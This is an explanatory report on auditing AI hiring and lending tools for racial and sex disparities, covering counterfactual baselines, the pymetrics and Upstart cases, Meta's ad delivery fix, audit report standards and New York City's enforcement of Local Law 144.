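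Title VII still contains the disparate-impact liability that Congress wrote into it in 1991. The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, though employers are likely to use its arguments in court. The Guidelines were not binding law either. Title VII lets the EEOC issue legislative regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, as the agency notes in its regulatory plan (EEOC, 2026). Individuals can still sue, and HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) notes that liability under state and local laws remains. Former agency leaders have warned that the opinion creates risks for employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that stopped testing because federal agencies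 had lost interest could still face a private lawsuit and have no evidence to defend its tool.

Measured gaps also remain relevant to claims of intentional discrimination. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the new rules from several federal departments distinguish using a statistical disparity as evidence of intent from imposing liability for the disparity itself. If an audit finds a ratio of 0.64 and the employer keeps using the tool without asking why, a court might consider that when judging the employer's intent.

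The federal changes may affect New York's audits in a more practical way. The city takes its racial and ethnic categories from the EEO-1 form, on which companies with at least 100 employees have reported the make-up of their workforce since 1966. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending this requirement, arguing that it did not need the data to enforce the law and that collecting them was a substantial burden (Greene, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, 2026). On 8 December it voted 2–1 to do so (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). Local Law 144 still requires the impact ratios, but the city may have to write the categories into its own rules. Employers that stop collecting the data for the federal government may also stop asking applicants for them, which would leave auditors with even more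 records of unknown race and gender.

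## Judging whether the system widens inequities

An impact ratio of 0.75 among an employer's applicants shows a disparity, but not whether the model made it larger. The ratio might have been 0.60 when recruiters read every résumé themselves. To find out, the auditor needs to estimate what would have happened to the same people without the system (a counterfactual baseline), which New York City's hiring law does not require.

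Two invented employers show why it matters:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employer, recruiters | 20% | 12% | 8 points | 0.60 |
| First employer, model | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 0.75 |
| Second employer, recruiters | 20% | 19% | 1 point | 0.95 |
| Second employer, model | 20% | 17% | 3 points | 0.85 |

The first employer's model fails the four-fifths rule although it narrowed the gap, and the second's passes although it tripled the gap. If the first employer reacted only to the ratio, it might scrap the model and go back to a process with a ratio of 0.60.

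The auditor also has to decide what "without the system" means. Without it, recruiters would rarely read every application carefully. If an employer receives 5,000 applications and its recruiters used to read the first 300 to arrive, the baseline is that practice and whatever gap it produced. For a lender, the alternative may be an older scoring formula.

### Estimating the change

A randomised rollout gives the most reliable estimate. The employer randomly assigns each vacancy to the model or the old process, and the auditor compares the gap between groups under each. Randomising vacancies is better than randomising applicants, because a recruiter who sees scores for half of a list may start to judge the other half differently. The employer has to agree to the trial before launch, keep some vacancies on the old process for months, and record applicants' sex and race in the same way for all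 vacancies.

Measuring a change in a gap takes far more data than measuring the gap. With 1,000 applicants from each group on each side, the first employer's 3-point improvement has a standard error of about 2.4 points and could easily be due to chance. The trial would need about 4,800 applicants from each group on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, and more if applicants for the same vacancy tend to have similar results.

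If the model is already in use, the auditor can compare the gap before and after launch, using similar jobs without the model as a comparison group. Suppose the first employer introduced its model only for sales jobs. The gap there narrowed from 8 points to 5, but in customer support, where recruiters worked without the model, it narrowed from 8 points to 6. The auditor would then estimate that the model narrowed the gap by 1 point, not 3. This assumes that without the model, the gap in sales would have narrowed as much as it did in support, which is more believable if the two gaps had moved together in earlier years. The employer must also have kept dated records from well before the launch.

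A cheaper method is to replay past cases. The auditor runs the model on old applications that recruiters have already ruled on, has it select the same number of people as they did, and compares the two sets of selections. Selective labels matter less here, because the auditor can calculate selection rates without knowing how well anyone would have done the job. The employer has to supply the original applications, the recruiters' decisions and the deployed version of the model, and the vendor must not have trained the model on those applications. A replay can't show how recruiters would have used the model's scores, or whether different people would have applied.

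An employer can also keep checking after launch. In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, Sarah Bana of Chapman University advised employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare.

### Evidence in both directions

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) uses US mortgage records to compare a traditional statistical model of default with a machine learning model. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the machine learning model's predictions. In a simulated lending market, lenders using machine learning accepted slightly more borrowers, and the gaps in acceptance between racial and ethnic groups narrowed slightly. An auditor who checked only approvals would therefore have reported an improvement and missed that the gaps in interest rates widened.

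Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change to the new model fitting the relationship between borrowers' finances and default more flexibly, and less of it to the model inferring borrowers' race from other inputs. Removing inputs that indicate race would therefore not have prevented most of the widening. But their figures come from a simulated market and from loans that earlier lenders had chosen to make.

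The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) required Upstart, a US lending platform that uses machine learning and data on borrowers' education, to run periodic tests comparing access to credit under its model with a baseline. In results that the company supplied and the bureau published in 2019, Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a hypothetical traditional model. The increase was between 23% and 29% for every racial, ethnic and sex group tested.

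A system can approve loans for more people in both groups and leave the disparity between them almost unchanged. If approval rates of 40% and 30% both rise by a quarter, to 50% and 37.5%, the impact ratio stays at 0.75 and the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 12.5. Whether that counts as widening an inequity depends on the measure.

Bo Cowgill ran a field experiment at a technology company that was hiring software engineers. Some applicants whom a model rated highly went straight to an interview, while recruiters screened the others as usual. The model did better than the recruiters partly because it picked people they tended to pass over, such as applicants without referrals or elite university degrees. This is good evidence that the model widened access for people with unusual backgrounds, though not necessarily for any particular racial group.

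Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci (2023) ran two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. Evaluators who did not see an AI score rated women lower than men, and showing evaluators the scores closed that gap. In some comparisons, using AI more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants. But a study cited in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that people's judgements were more discriminatory with algorithmic recommendations than without them.

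Models can differ from each other as much as they differ from a recruiter. For example, Li and colleagues tested two models on past applications, and one raised the Black and Hispanic share of those selected while the other lowered it. An auditor therefore can't assume that a tool narrows or widens a gap just because similar tools did.

### One vendor and 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues carried out the largest study so far of a hiring vendor's real recommendations. The vendor, pymetrics, whose code the Northeastern team had audited in 2020, gave the researchers records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could not edit or veto the findings. Its models recommended 58.2% of applicants per position on average. The researchers treated the rest as rejected, because an employer with more than 2,000 applications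 per position is unlikely to look at people the model did not recommend.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers also calculated the ratio separately for each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They flagged a position if a group's ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant. Because they were testing hundreds of positions, they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

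| | Positions flagged | Share of the group's applications that went to flagged positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian applicants | 5.3% | 14.7% |

The correction left only 0.8% of positions flagged for Hispanic applicants and 0.5% for white applicants, so chance is unlikely to explain the result for Black applicants. If Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

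Models that passed pymetrics' own pre-release test, which the Northeastern team had checked, could still produce a ratio below 0.80 among an employer's actual applicants. The researchers don't know why. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games is related to race, and she notes that the models were trained on data from employers' existing staff, who may not have been very diverse.

About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and many were outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal force. The study also did not compare the models with what the same employers' recruiters would have done, so it measured disparities without showing that the models had increased them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, nonetheless states that the tools "increase racial bias". Bana was more careful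 when she told Smith that "there is no causal evidence in our paper".

Harver, which owns the vendor pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment from Lichtenberg (2026) for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, and Marketplace (2026) could not reach pymetrics before publication. Pymetrics had earlier done its own analysis, which pooled all positions, and found no disparities large enough to prompt legal scrutiny.

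### Applicants rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also measured how often the models rejected the same person for every position. This happened to 10% of people who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten. If each decision were independent and every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, only about 3% of people who applied for four positions would be rejected for all four. The researchers calculated the expected rates using each position's actual rejection rate and found that more people were rejected for every position than independence would predict, whatever the number of applications.

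Part of the explanation is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so someone who applied again in that time could be judged on the same results. In at least 42 cases, different employers also used the same model, though few people applied to two employers that shared one.

An audit of one employer cannot detect whether several employers are rejecting the same people. Suppose five employers each reject 40 of the same 100 applicants. If they all reject the same 40, then 40 people are shut out of all five employers, compared with about one person if the five decisions are independent. Each employer's records show 40 rejections either way, and the impact ratios can be identical too. To tell the difference, an auditor needs records that link each person's applications across employers, which the vendor may hold but an employer does not.

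*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that a single firm may see no problem if its model rejects people with gaps in their employment. But if most employers in an industry use the same rule, those people may have nowhere else to apply. The paper proposes that the EEOC collect information on who is rejected and how far the rejections repeat across employers.

The comparison with independent decisions has a weakness, because careful recruiters would also agree about many applicants. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and each recruiter rejects 20% of them, while the other half are weak and each recruiter rejects 64% of them. Four recruiters who never consult each other would unanimously reject about 8.5% of applicants, compared with 3.1% if every applicant had the same 42% chance of rejection by each recruiter.

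Bommasani and colleagues tried to meet this objection with data from an earlier experiment, in which experimenters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections closely matched the rate expected if employers decided independently. But the experimenters had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, so employers had few weak applicants to agree on rejecting. The pymetrics result shows that rejections cluster on the same people, but it is still uncertain how much of the clustering comes from sharing a vendor. The researchers acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' quality.

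Their simulation is better evidence of applicants' options. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom had usable results. Each of those 939 received recommendations from at least 52 models. When the researchers limited each person to a more realistic set of positions, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

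### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A company can also compare its model with others it could have used. This can show whether there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or rule that serves the business purpose about as well with smaller disparities. Such an alternative can exist even when the model improves on human decisions.

The most detailed public search for one involved Upstart. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart's use of education data could disadvantage graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed this, but then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, that the law firm Relman Colfax would act as an independent monitor and publish its findings.

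The monitor first looked for inputs that worked mainly as substitutes for race, national origin, sex or age. It found none, though it could not rule out that combinations of inputs worked this way. It then compared approval rates, using an impact ratio of 0.90 as its threshold, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule. Only Black applicants fell below it. Under the monitor's method, a low ratio meant that it had to search for alternatives, but it did not treat the ratio as a violation of the law.

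The search worked by changing the model's settings and trying many combinations of inputs. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) gives results for two of the candidates:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in Upstart's error measure | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | At least 0.90 |
| Change in accepted loan offers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
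| Change in expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so it would gain directly from either model, while its lenders and investors would bear the expected loss. The profit figures are based on the assumption that the existing model's predictions are perfectly correct, which the monitor knew to be false. The figures probably overstate the cost, because the existing model seemed to predict more defaults than occurred.

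The monitor's treatment of uncertainty led it to consider Model 2, but not Model 4, a likely alternative. It estimated that the existing model's average error was uncertain by about 10 points, or about 5 by a narrower calculation, and Model 2 fell within both ranges. The monitor argued that since Upstart was willing to use a model whose performance might vary that much, a court could well find that an alternative within the same range met Upstart's business needs.

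Upstart objected that this was the wrong comparison. It tests both models on the same sets of loans and measures the difference between them. Suppose the existing model's error varies from 90 to 110 points across five sets of loans, and the alternative's error is 3 to 5 points higher on every set. That difference is well within the existing model's 20-point spread, but the alternative is consistently worse. Upstart's method is the better way to establish that one model is less accurate, but it does not settle the monitor's question of whether a difference that small matters to the business.

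One of the monitor's experiments suggested that a baseline model's accuracy advantage over a less discriminatory alternative may not last. The monitor trained both models on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of five subsets. The monitor interpreted this with caution because it had used later data to choose the alternative's inputs and had no outcomes for rejected applicants. But the result fits a common problem with prediction models, where a small advantage on old data can disappear when conditions change.

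Upstart and the monitor never agreed. Relman Colfax (2024), in the final report of the same title, records that Upstart adopted nearly all of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but declined this one. The monitor warned that if an alternative has to match the existing model exactly, companies will rarely adopt one, because they have already tuned the existing model to score well on that measure. Even elaborate testing, the monitor said, could then become "window-dressing". The monitor also accepted that a court might side with Upstart. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024), Nat Hoopes of Upstart said that the company's own measures achieved the same fairness objectives, which the monitor had not verified.

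Timing was also an obstacle, because Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished testing. The monitor therefore recommended only that Upstart apply the same method to later versions, not that it adopt Model 2 itself. An auditor who takes a year to find an alternative model may finish after the company has stopped using the original.

The legal pressure to search for less discriminatory alternatives has since weakened. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB's new rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The rule, which took effect in July 2026, removes a test that, like the one under Title VII, could require a lender to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says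 it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the act.

### Verifying a repair to Meta's advertising system

Researchers found that Facebook's algorithms showed housing and job advertisements to audiences skewed by race and sex, even when the advertiser had chosen a balanced audience. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc* describes the resulting lawsuit over housing advertisements and the June 2022 settlement. Under the settlement, Meta changed its system by building a Variance Reduction System, and then had to have an outsider check the result.

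The system compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but receive only 40% of the impressions (the times the advertisement appears on a screen), the variance is 10 percentage points. The system then adjusts how strongly the advertisement competes for space on different users' screens. Meta and the Justice Department agreed that by the end of 2023 the variance would have to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. Court oversight was to last until June 2026.

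Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the outside reviewer, and the Justice Department consented. Guidehouse's task was to review each of Meta's compliance reports and verify that the figures met the agreed targets. The task did not include assessing whether the measure in the settlement captured access to housing.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined the system using only tools available to ordinary advertisers. They found that it reduced variance but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw an advertisement for the same budget.

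The researchers also identified weaknesses in the settlement's terms. The settlement counts impressions instead of people, so Meta could reduce the variance by repeatedly showing an advertisement to women who had already seen it. It also allows levelling down, in which a gap closes because the better-served group loses access. The researchers tested an alternative method that reached more people in every group at a lower cost to advertisers, so reducing the skew did not require the extra cost.

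### How people respond to the model

Reviewers may follow a biased model, even though employers often point to human review as a safeguard. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 participants, who chose candidates for 16 kinds of job with or without simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one racial group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases when the bias was severe.

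The participants were not an employer's own recruiters and had no stake in whom they chose, so the exact figure may not apply to a real workplace. The experiment still undermines any claim that a person's final decision is enough to remove a model's bias. An auditor can test human review by giving recruiters the same applications with and without the scores, or with some scores altered, and comparing their choices.

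People can also introduce a gap by overruling a model more often for one group than for another. Alex Albright (2019) studied a reform in Kentucky that made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. An auditor who only re-ran the scores would have missed this. The auditor should therefore compare how often recruiters overrule the model for each group among applicants with similar scores.

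### People who never enter the records

Some effects occur before the employer has an application to score. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women start applying for a job. Under the old process, 800 of each finish and the employer interviews 160 of each. After the employer adds an AI interview, 800 men but only 500 women finish, and the model selects 20% of the finishers in each group. The impact ratio among finished applications is 1.00. But the employer now interviews 160 men and 100 women, so the ratio among people who started is 0.63.

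AI can also narrow inequities. In experiments by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, telling applicants that AI would assess them reduced the gap between men's and women's rates of completing applications. The auditor should ask for records of abandoned applications, including figures from before the tool's launch. Comparisons by sex or race are less certain for these than for finished applications, because applicants who gave up early may not have stated either.

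Auditors have even less data on people who never saw a lender's advertisements. Relman Colfax warned lenders not to be reassured by an underwriting model with no disparities if their marketing had already screened out disadvantaged people. The Upstart monitorship did not cover marketing. To check it, an auditor would need data on who saw each advertisement, which the lender may not have but an advertising platform such as Meta may.

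### What the auditor measures and what someone has to judge

People with different ideas of fairness could accept an auditor's measurements of the gap between groups, the model's effect on it and the trade-offs of using an alternative. They would still disagree about which baseline to use, which causes of a gap are acceptable and how much accuracy a company should give up to reduce it.

The first employer's model raised the ratio from 0.60 to 0.75. Someone who compares the model with existing practice would keep it, because group B does better and group A does no worse. Someone who thinks the recruiters were discriminating would reject their record as a standard and ask why any unexplained gap remains. A supporter of the disparate impact approach would ask whether another model could select good employees about as well with a ratio of, say, 0.85. On a view closer to the current federal position,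 fairness requires applying the same job-related criteria to everyone without intending to discriminate, and an unequal result is not unfair in itself.

Upstart and its critics disagreed partly about who is responsible for past racial inequities. Upstart told National Mortgage News that gaps in loan approvals were "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", including in credit scores. This may well be true, and it would explain why a model that predicts default equally well for everyone could still approve some groups less often. It does not settle whether a lender should accept slightly lower profits to avoid perpetuating those inequities.

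People also disagree about levelling down, which narrows the gap between groups without helping the worse-off one. If an employer cuts selection rates from 20% and 12% to 10% and 9%, the ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.90, even though a smaller share of each group is selected. Whether this counts as progress depends on whether one cares only about the gap or most about the worse-off group. The audit criteria should therefore state whether the disadvantaged group's selection rate has to rise.

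Even if every racial group had the same selection rate, some people could still be rejected by every employer because of how they play a game. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have argued that one employer may do little wrong by making an arbitrary decision, but that the same arbitrary rule across a whole sector can unfairly deny someone opportunities. Others would see no unfairness if the games predict job performance well. Evidence on whether they do would narrow that disagreement, but the pymetrics study had none.

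## Writing, reading and enforcing the audit report

Most people who rely on an audit see only the report, and often only a summary of it. An employer choosing a screening tool can't repeat the tests, and a regulator rarely does, so the report has to state what the auditor tested and how far the result applies.

### What a report has to state

Suppose an auditor has finished testing version 3.2 of the invented résumé screener, which selected 300 of 600 applicants in group A and 128 of 400 in group B. A report that readers could check might include these entries:

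| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2 with a cut-off of 70, ranking applicants for sales jobs at one employer |
| Data | All 1,030 applications from January to June, from the employer's application system |
| Who ran the tests | The employer calculated the rates, and the auditor recalculated them and looked up 50 applicants from confirmation emails in the file |
| Exclusions | 30 applicants who did not state their group, of whom the model selected 12 |
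| Result | An impact ratio of 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Criterion | An impact ratio of at least 0.80 |
| Opinion | Does not meet the criterion (reasonable assurance) |
| Limits | No evidence on later versions, other employers, age, disability or how well high scorers do the job |

The entry on exclusions lets readers test the opinion. The ratio would be highest if, of the 30 missing applicants, all 12 whom the model selected were in group B and all 18 whom it rejected were in group A. Even then it would be only 0.70, so the screener fails whichever groups those applicants belonged to.

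New York City's hiring law requires some of these entries, but not a confidence interval or an overall opinion. The published summary must give the date the employer began using the tool, but this date does not identify the version the auditor tested.

### A proposed disclosure standard

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) proposes a standard of nine disclosures for fairness audits that compare several methods of reducing disparities and recommend one.

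| Field | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| 1. Candidates | Every method the audit could have recommended |
| 2. Selection rule | How the audit chose between them, including how much loss of accuracy it allowed and how it broke ties |
| 3. Equivalent candidates | Which methods produced identical predictions |
| 4. Rerun baseline | How much the result changes when the auditor repeats the audit with complete demographic data and a different random seed |
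| 5. Available data | How many people's demographic data the auditor had |
| 6. Pattern of missing data | Whether some groups' data were missing more often than others' |
| 7. Combined groups | Gaps between combinations such as race and sex, next to the gaps for each alone |
| 8. Worst-served group | The lowest accuracy in any group, next to the accuracy for everyone |
| 9. Identity of that group | Which group is worst served, and how often this changes between runs |

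Tomar tested the need for these fields on US census data, with four prediction tasks such as whether a person has a job. The audit recommended either an ordinary model or one of four methods meant to make it fairer. When Tomar hid some or all of the demographic data from those methods, the recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. It changed in 53.8% when Tomar kept all the data and repeated the audit with a different random seed. Without field 4, a reader would blame the missing data for changes that occur more often when the audit is just rerun.

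The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because a rerun also drew a different sample of records. Tomar therefore concludes only that hiding demographic data changed the recommendation less than repeating the whole audit did. The experiment also always used complete demographic data to measure the gaps, so its result does not apply to audits like that of Eightfold's Matching Model, where most applicants' race was missing from the measurement itself.

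Another example shows the value of field 2. One of the methods set separate thresholds for each group to equalise their error rates. In 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap by race or sex, it also widened the gap between combined groups or made the model less accurate for the worst-served one. But only 1.7% of those cases met the audit's rule that accuracy may fall by no more than one percentage point, so the 94.2% mostly describes versions that an auditor following the rule would not have recommended. Among the cases that met the rule, the share was 61.7%, which Tomar could not distinguish from the 55.0% that came from rerunning the ordinary model.

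Fields 1 to 3 matter mainly when an audit searches for a less discriminatory alternative, as the Upstart monitor did. The other fields also suit an audit of one finished tool. If a screener uses a language model that can score the same résumé differently each time, the auditor can run the same applications through it five times. A published ratio of 0.82 is not a reliable pass if the five runs range from 0.77 to 0.84.

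Tomar says New York City's law already covers much of fields 5, 7 and 8, but knows of no existing standard that covers fields 3, 4 or 9. Meeting Tomar's standard would take little more than one extra run and would require no new demographic data. But Tomar has not yet tested it with regulators or buyers, and nine technical entries may be more than many of them will read.

### Questions about a report marked "pass"

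A buyer or regulator can learn a lot from a few questions:

- Are the version, cut-off and type of job in the report the ones in use here?
- What did the tool have to do to pass, and could it have passed with a ratio below 0.80?
- Who ran the tests, and did the auditor trace any records back to their source?
- How many people did the auditor leave out, and could they reverse the result?
- How large a gap could the test have missed?
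- What has changed since the last day covered by the data?
- Has the company commissioned other audits of this tool that it did not publish?

If the report doesn't answer a question, the buyer can ask the vendor before signing a contract. If the vendor can't say which version of the model the auditor tested, it probably can't show that the audit still applies.

### How long an opinion stays valid

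An audit opinion covers one version of a model, with particular settings and applicants, so it can go out of date as soon as any of these change. In New York City, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if it has had a bias audit within one year of that use, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. If an auditor reports in September on data from January to June, the employer can rely on the audit until the following September, when the oldest data will be 20 months old. The vendor could retrain the model several times before then.

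A better rule would combine a time limit with a list of changes that require new work:

| Change | Example | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor retrains it, or a supplier updates the general-purpose model underneath | Repeat the tests before the employer uses the new version |
| Settings | The employer raises the cut-off from 70 to 80 | Recalculate the rates from stored scores |
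| Applicants | The employer starts hiring in another country | Repeat the tests on the new applicants and compare them with the training data |
| Use | Recruiters stop reading the résumés of low scorers | Test again how recruiters use the scores |
| Purpose | The employer starts using a hiring score to decide promotions | Start a new audit with new criteria |

Changes in who applies are easy to overlook because the software stays the same. Suppose the screener selects 44% of group A. In group B, it selects 40% of people who apply through the employer's website and 20% of those who come from a job board. If 80% of group B's applicants use the website at the time of the audit, the group's selection rate is 36% and the impact ratio is 0.82. If the employer then advertises more on the job board and only half of group B's applicants use the website, the group's rate falls to 30% and the ratio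 to 0.68, even though the selection rate for each kind of applicant is the same as during the audit.

Employers can watch for such changes between audits, but monthly figures are noisy. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 50% and 45%, a ratio of 0.90. With 100 applicants from each group a month, the measured ratio will fall below 0.80 about one month in five by chance. Over a year, with 1,200 applicants from each group, the chance is below 1%. A running total is therefore a better trigger for a new audit than one bad month. The employer can also rescore a fixed set of old applications every month to catch changes that the vendor didn't announce.

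Readers also need the old reports to see whether a tool has improved. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, noticed that employers and auditors often erased the previous audit by posting a new one at the same web address. The researchers had to make their own permanent copies, and one report disappeared before they had saved it properly.

### What employers published under New York City's law

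Few employers have posted audits. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If two employers use the same model differently, the law may apply to only one of them. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have received a bad result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance",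 because outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a continuing violation at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. A published ratio of 0.64 could help a plaintiff bring such a case.

Selective publication makes the published results hard to interpret. The reports studied by Wright and colleagues contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.80. That might mean that most hiring tools meet the four-fifths rule, but the percentage could be this high even if many do not. Suppose 600 of 1,000 tools would pass an audit and 400 would fail. If employers publish 20% of the passes and 2% of the failures, the public sees 120 passes and 8 failures. About 94% of the published audits are passes, although only 60% of the tools would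 pass.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law does not cover all such software. Problems with the audits included missing demographic data, pooled results, questionable test data and measures that did not match how employers used the tools. When the researchers allowed for applicants of unknown race or sex, they found that many tools that appeared to satisfy the four-fifths rule could have violated it.

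People who work on these audits describe similar problems. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners for a 2024 study of the law. As Gerchick and colleagues summarise it, auditors struggled to get the data they needed and feared that the vague rules would let companies choose whichever figures suited them. The study also found that industry lobbying had influenced how the law defines the tools it covers. Getting access is especially difficult because the law places its duties on employers, while vendors usually hold the model and its training data.

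A central public register would solve some of these problems, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend one, along with standard formats and the preservation of old audits. But the register would contain only the audits that employers chose to file. For a missing audit to be informative, the city would also have to require employers that believe the law does not cover their tools to sign a statement saying so.

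### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two about hiring tools in that time. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the test calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one caller who was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

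Even a working hotline might receive few complaints, because rejected applicants usually can't tell whether software was involved, let alone whether the employer gave the software's score more weight than any other factor.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy advises companies on such audits, say these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The Comptroller did not prosecute anyone, so the violations remain potential, but borderline cases cannot explain a difference as large as 1 to 17. The department had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about these 32 companies, although both were available to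 it.

The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, so they had at least tried to comply. Neither review can show how many other employers used a covered tool and published nothing.

Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had already told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law. She described the department's approach as "education-first".

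In its reply to the Comptroller, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts more often, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations in other ways. It also did not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That argument is weak, because an agency that relies on complaints and has received only two would have little such evidence even if many employers were breaking the law.

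Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller, however, found that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the department had rarely tried it.

### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become much more active, though mostly in other areas. Sam Levine became commissioner in January 2026, and Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes his first months. The department sued a delivery company, settled with other delivery platforms for more than $5 million, and won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees. As of early April, Gibson Dunn listed no action under Local Law 144.

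AI became a higher priority for the department later in the year. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in the autumn Levine set out a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. By November the department had more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies in the city to inventory their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

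This could address the lack of expertise that Mayuga described. The reply to the Comptroller, which ruled out looking for violations beyond complaints, also predates Levine, so he may not feel bound by it. A simple start would be to ask large employers which hiring tools they use and why they have not published an audit.

New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Hoodline reports that a Council bill introduced in May would create an office to take complaints about AI through an online portal and recommend enforcement.

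### Do audits change products or protect companies?

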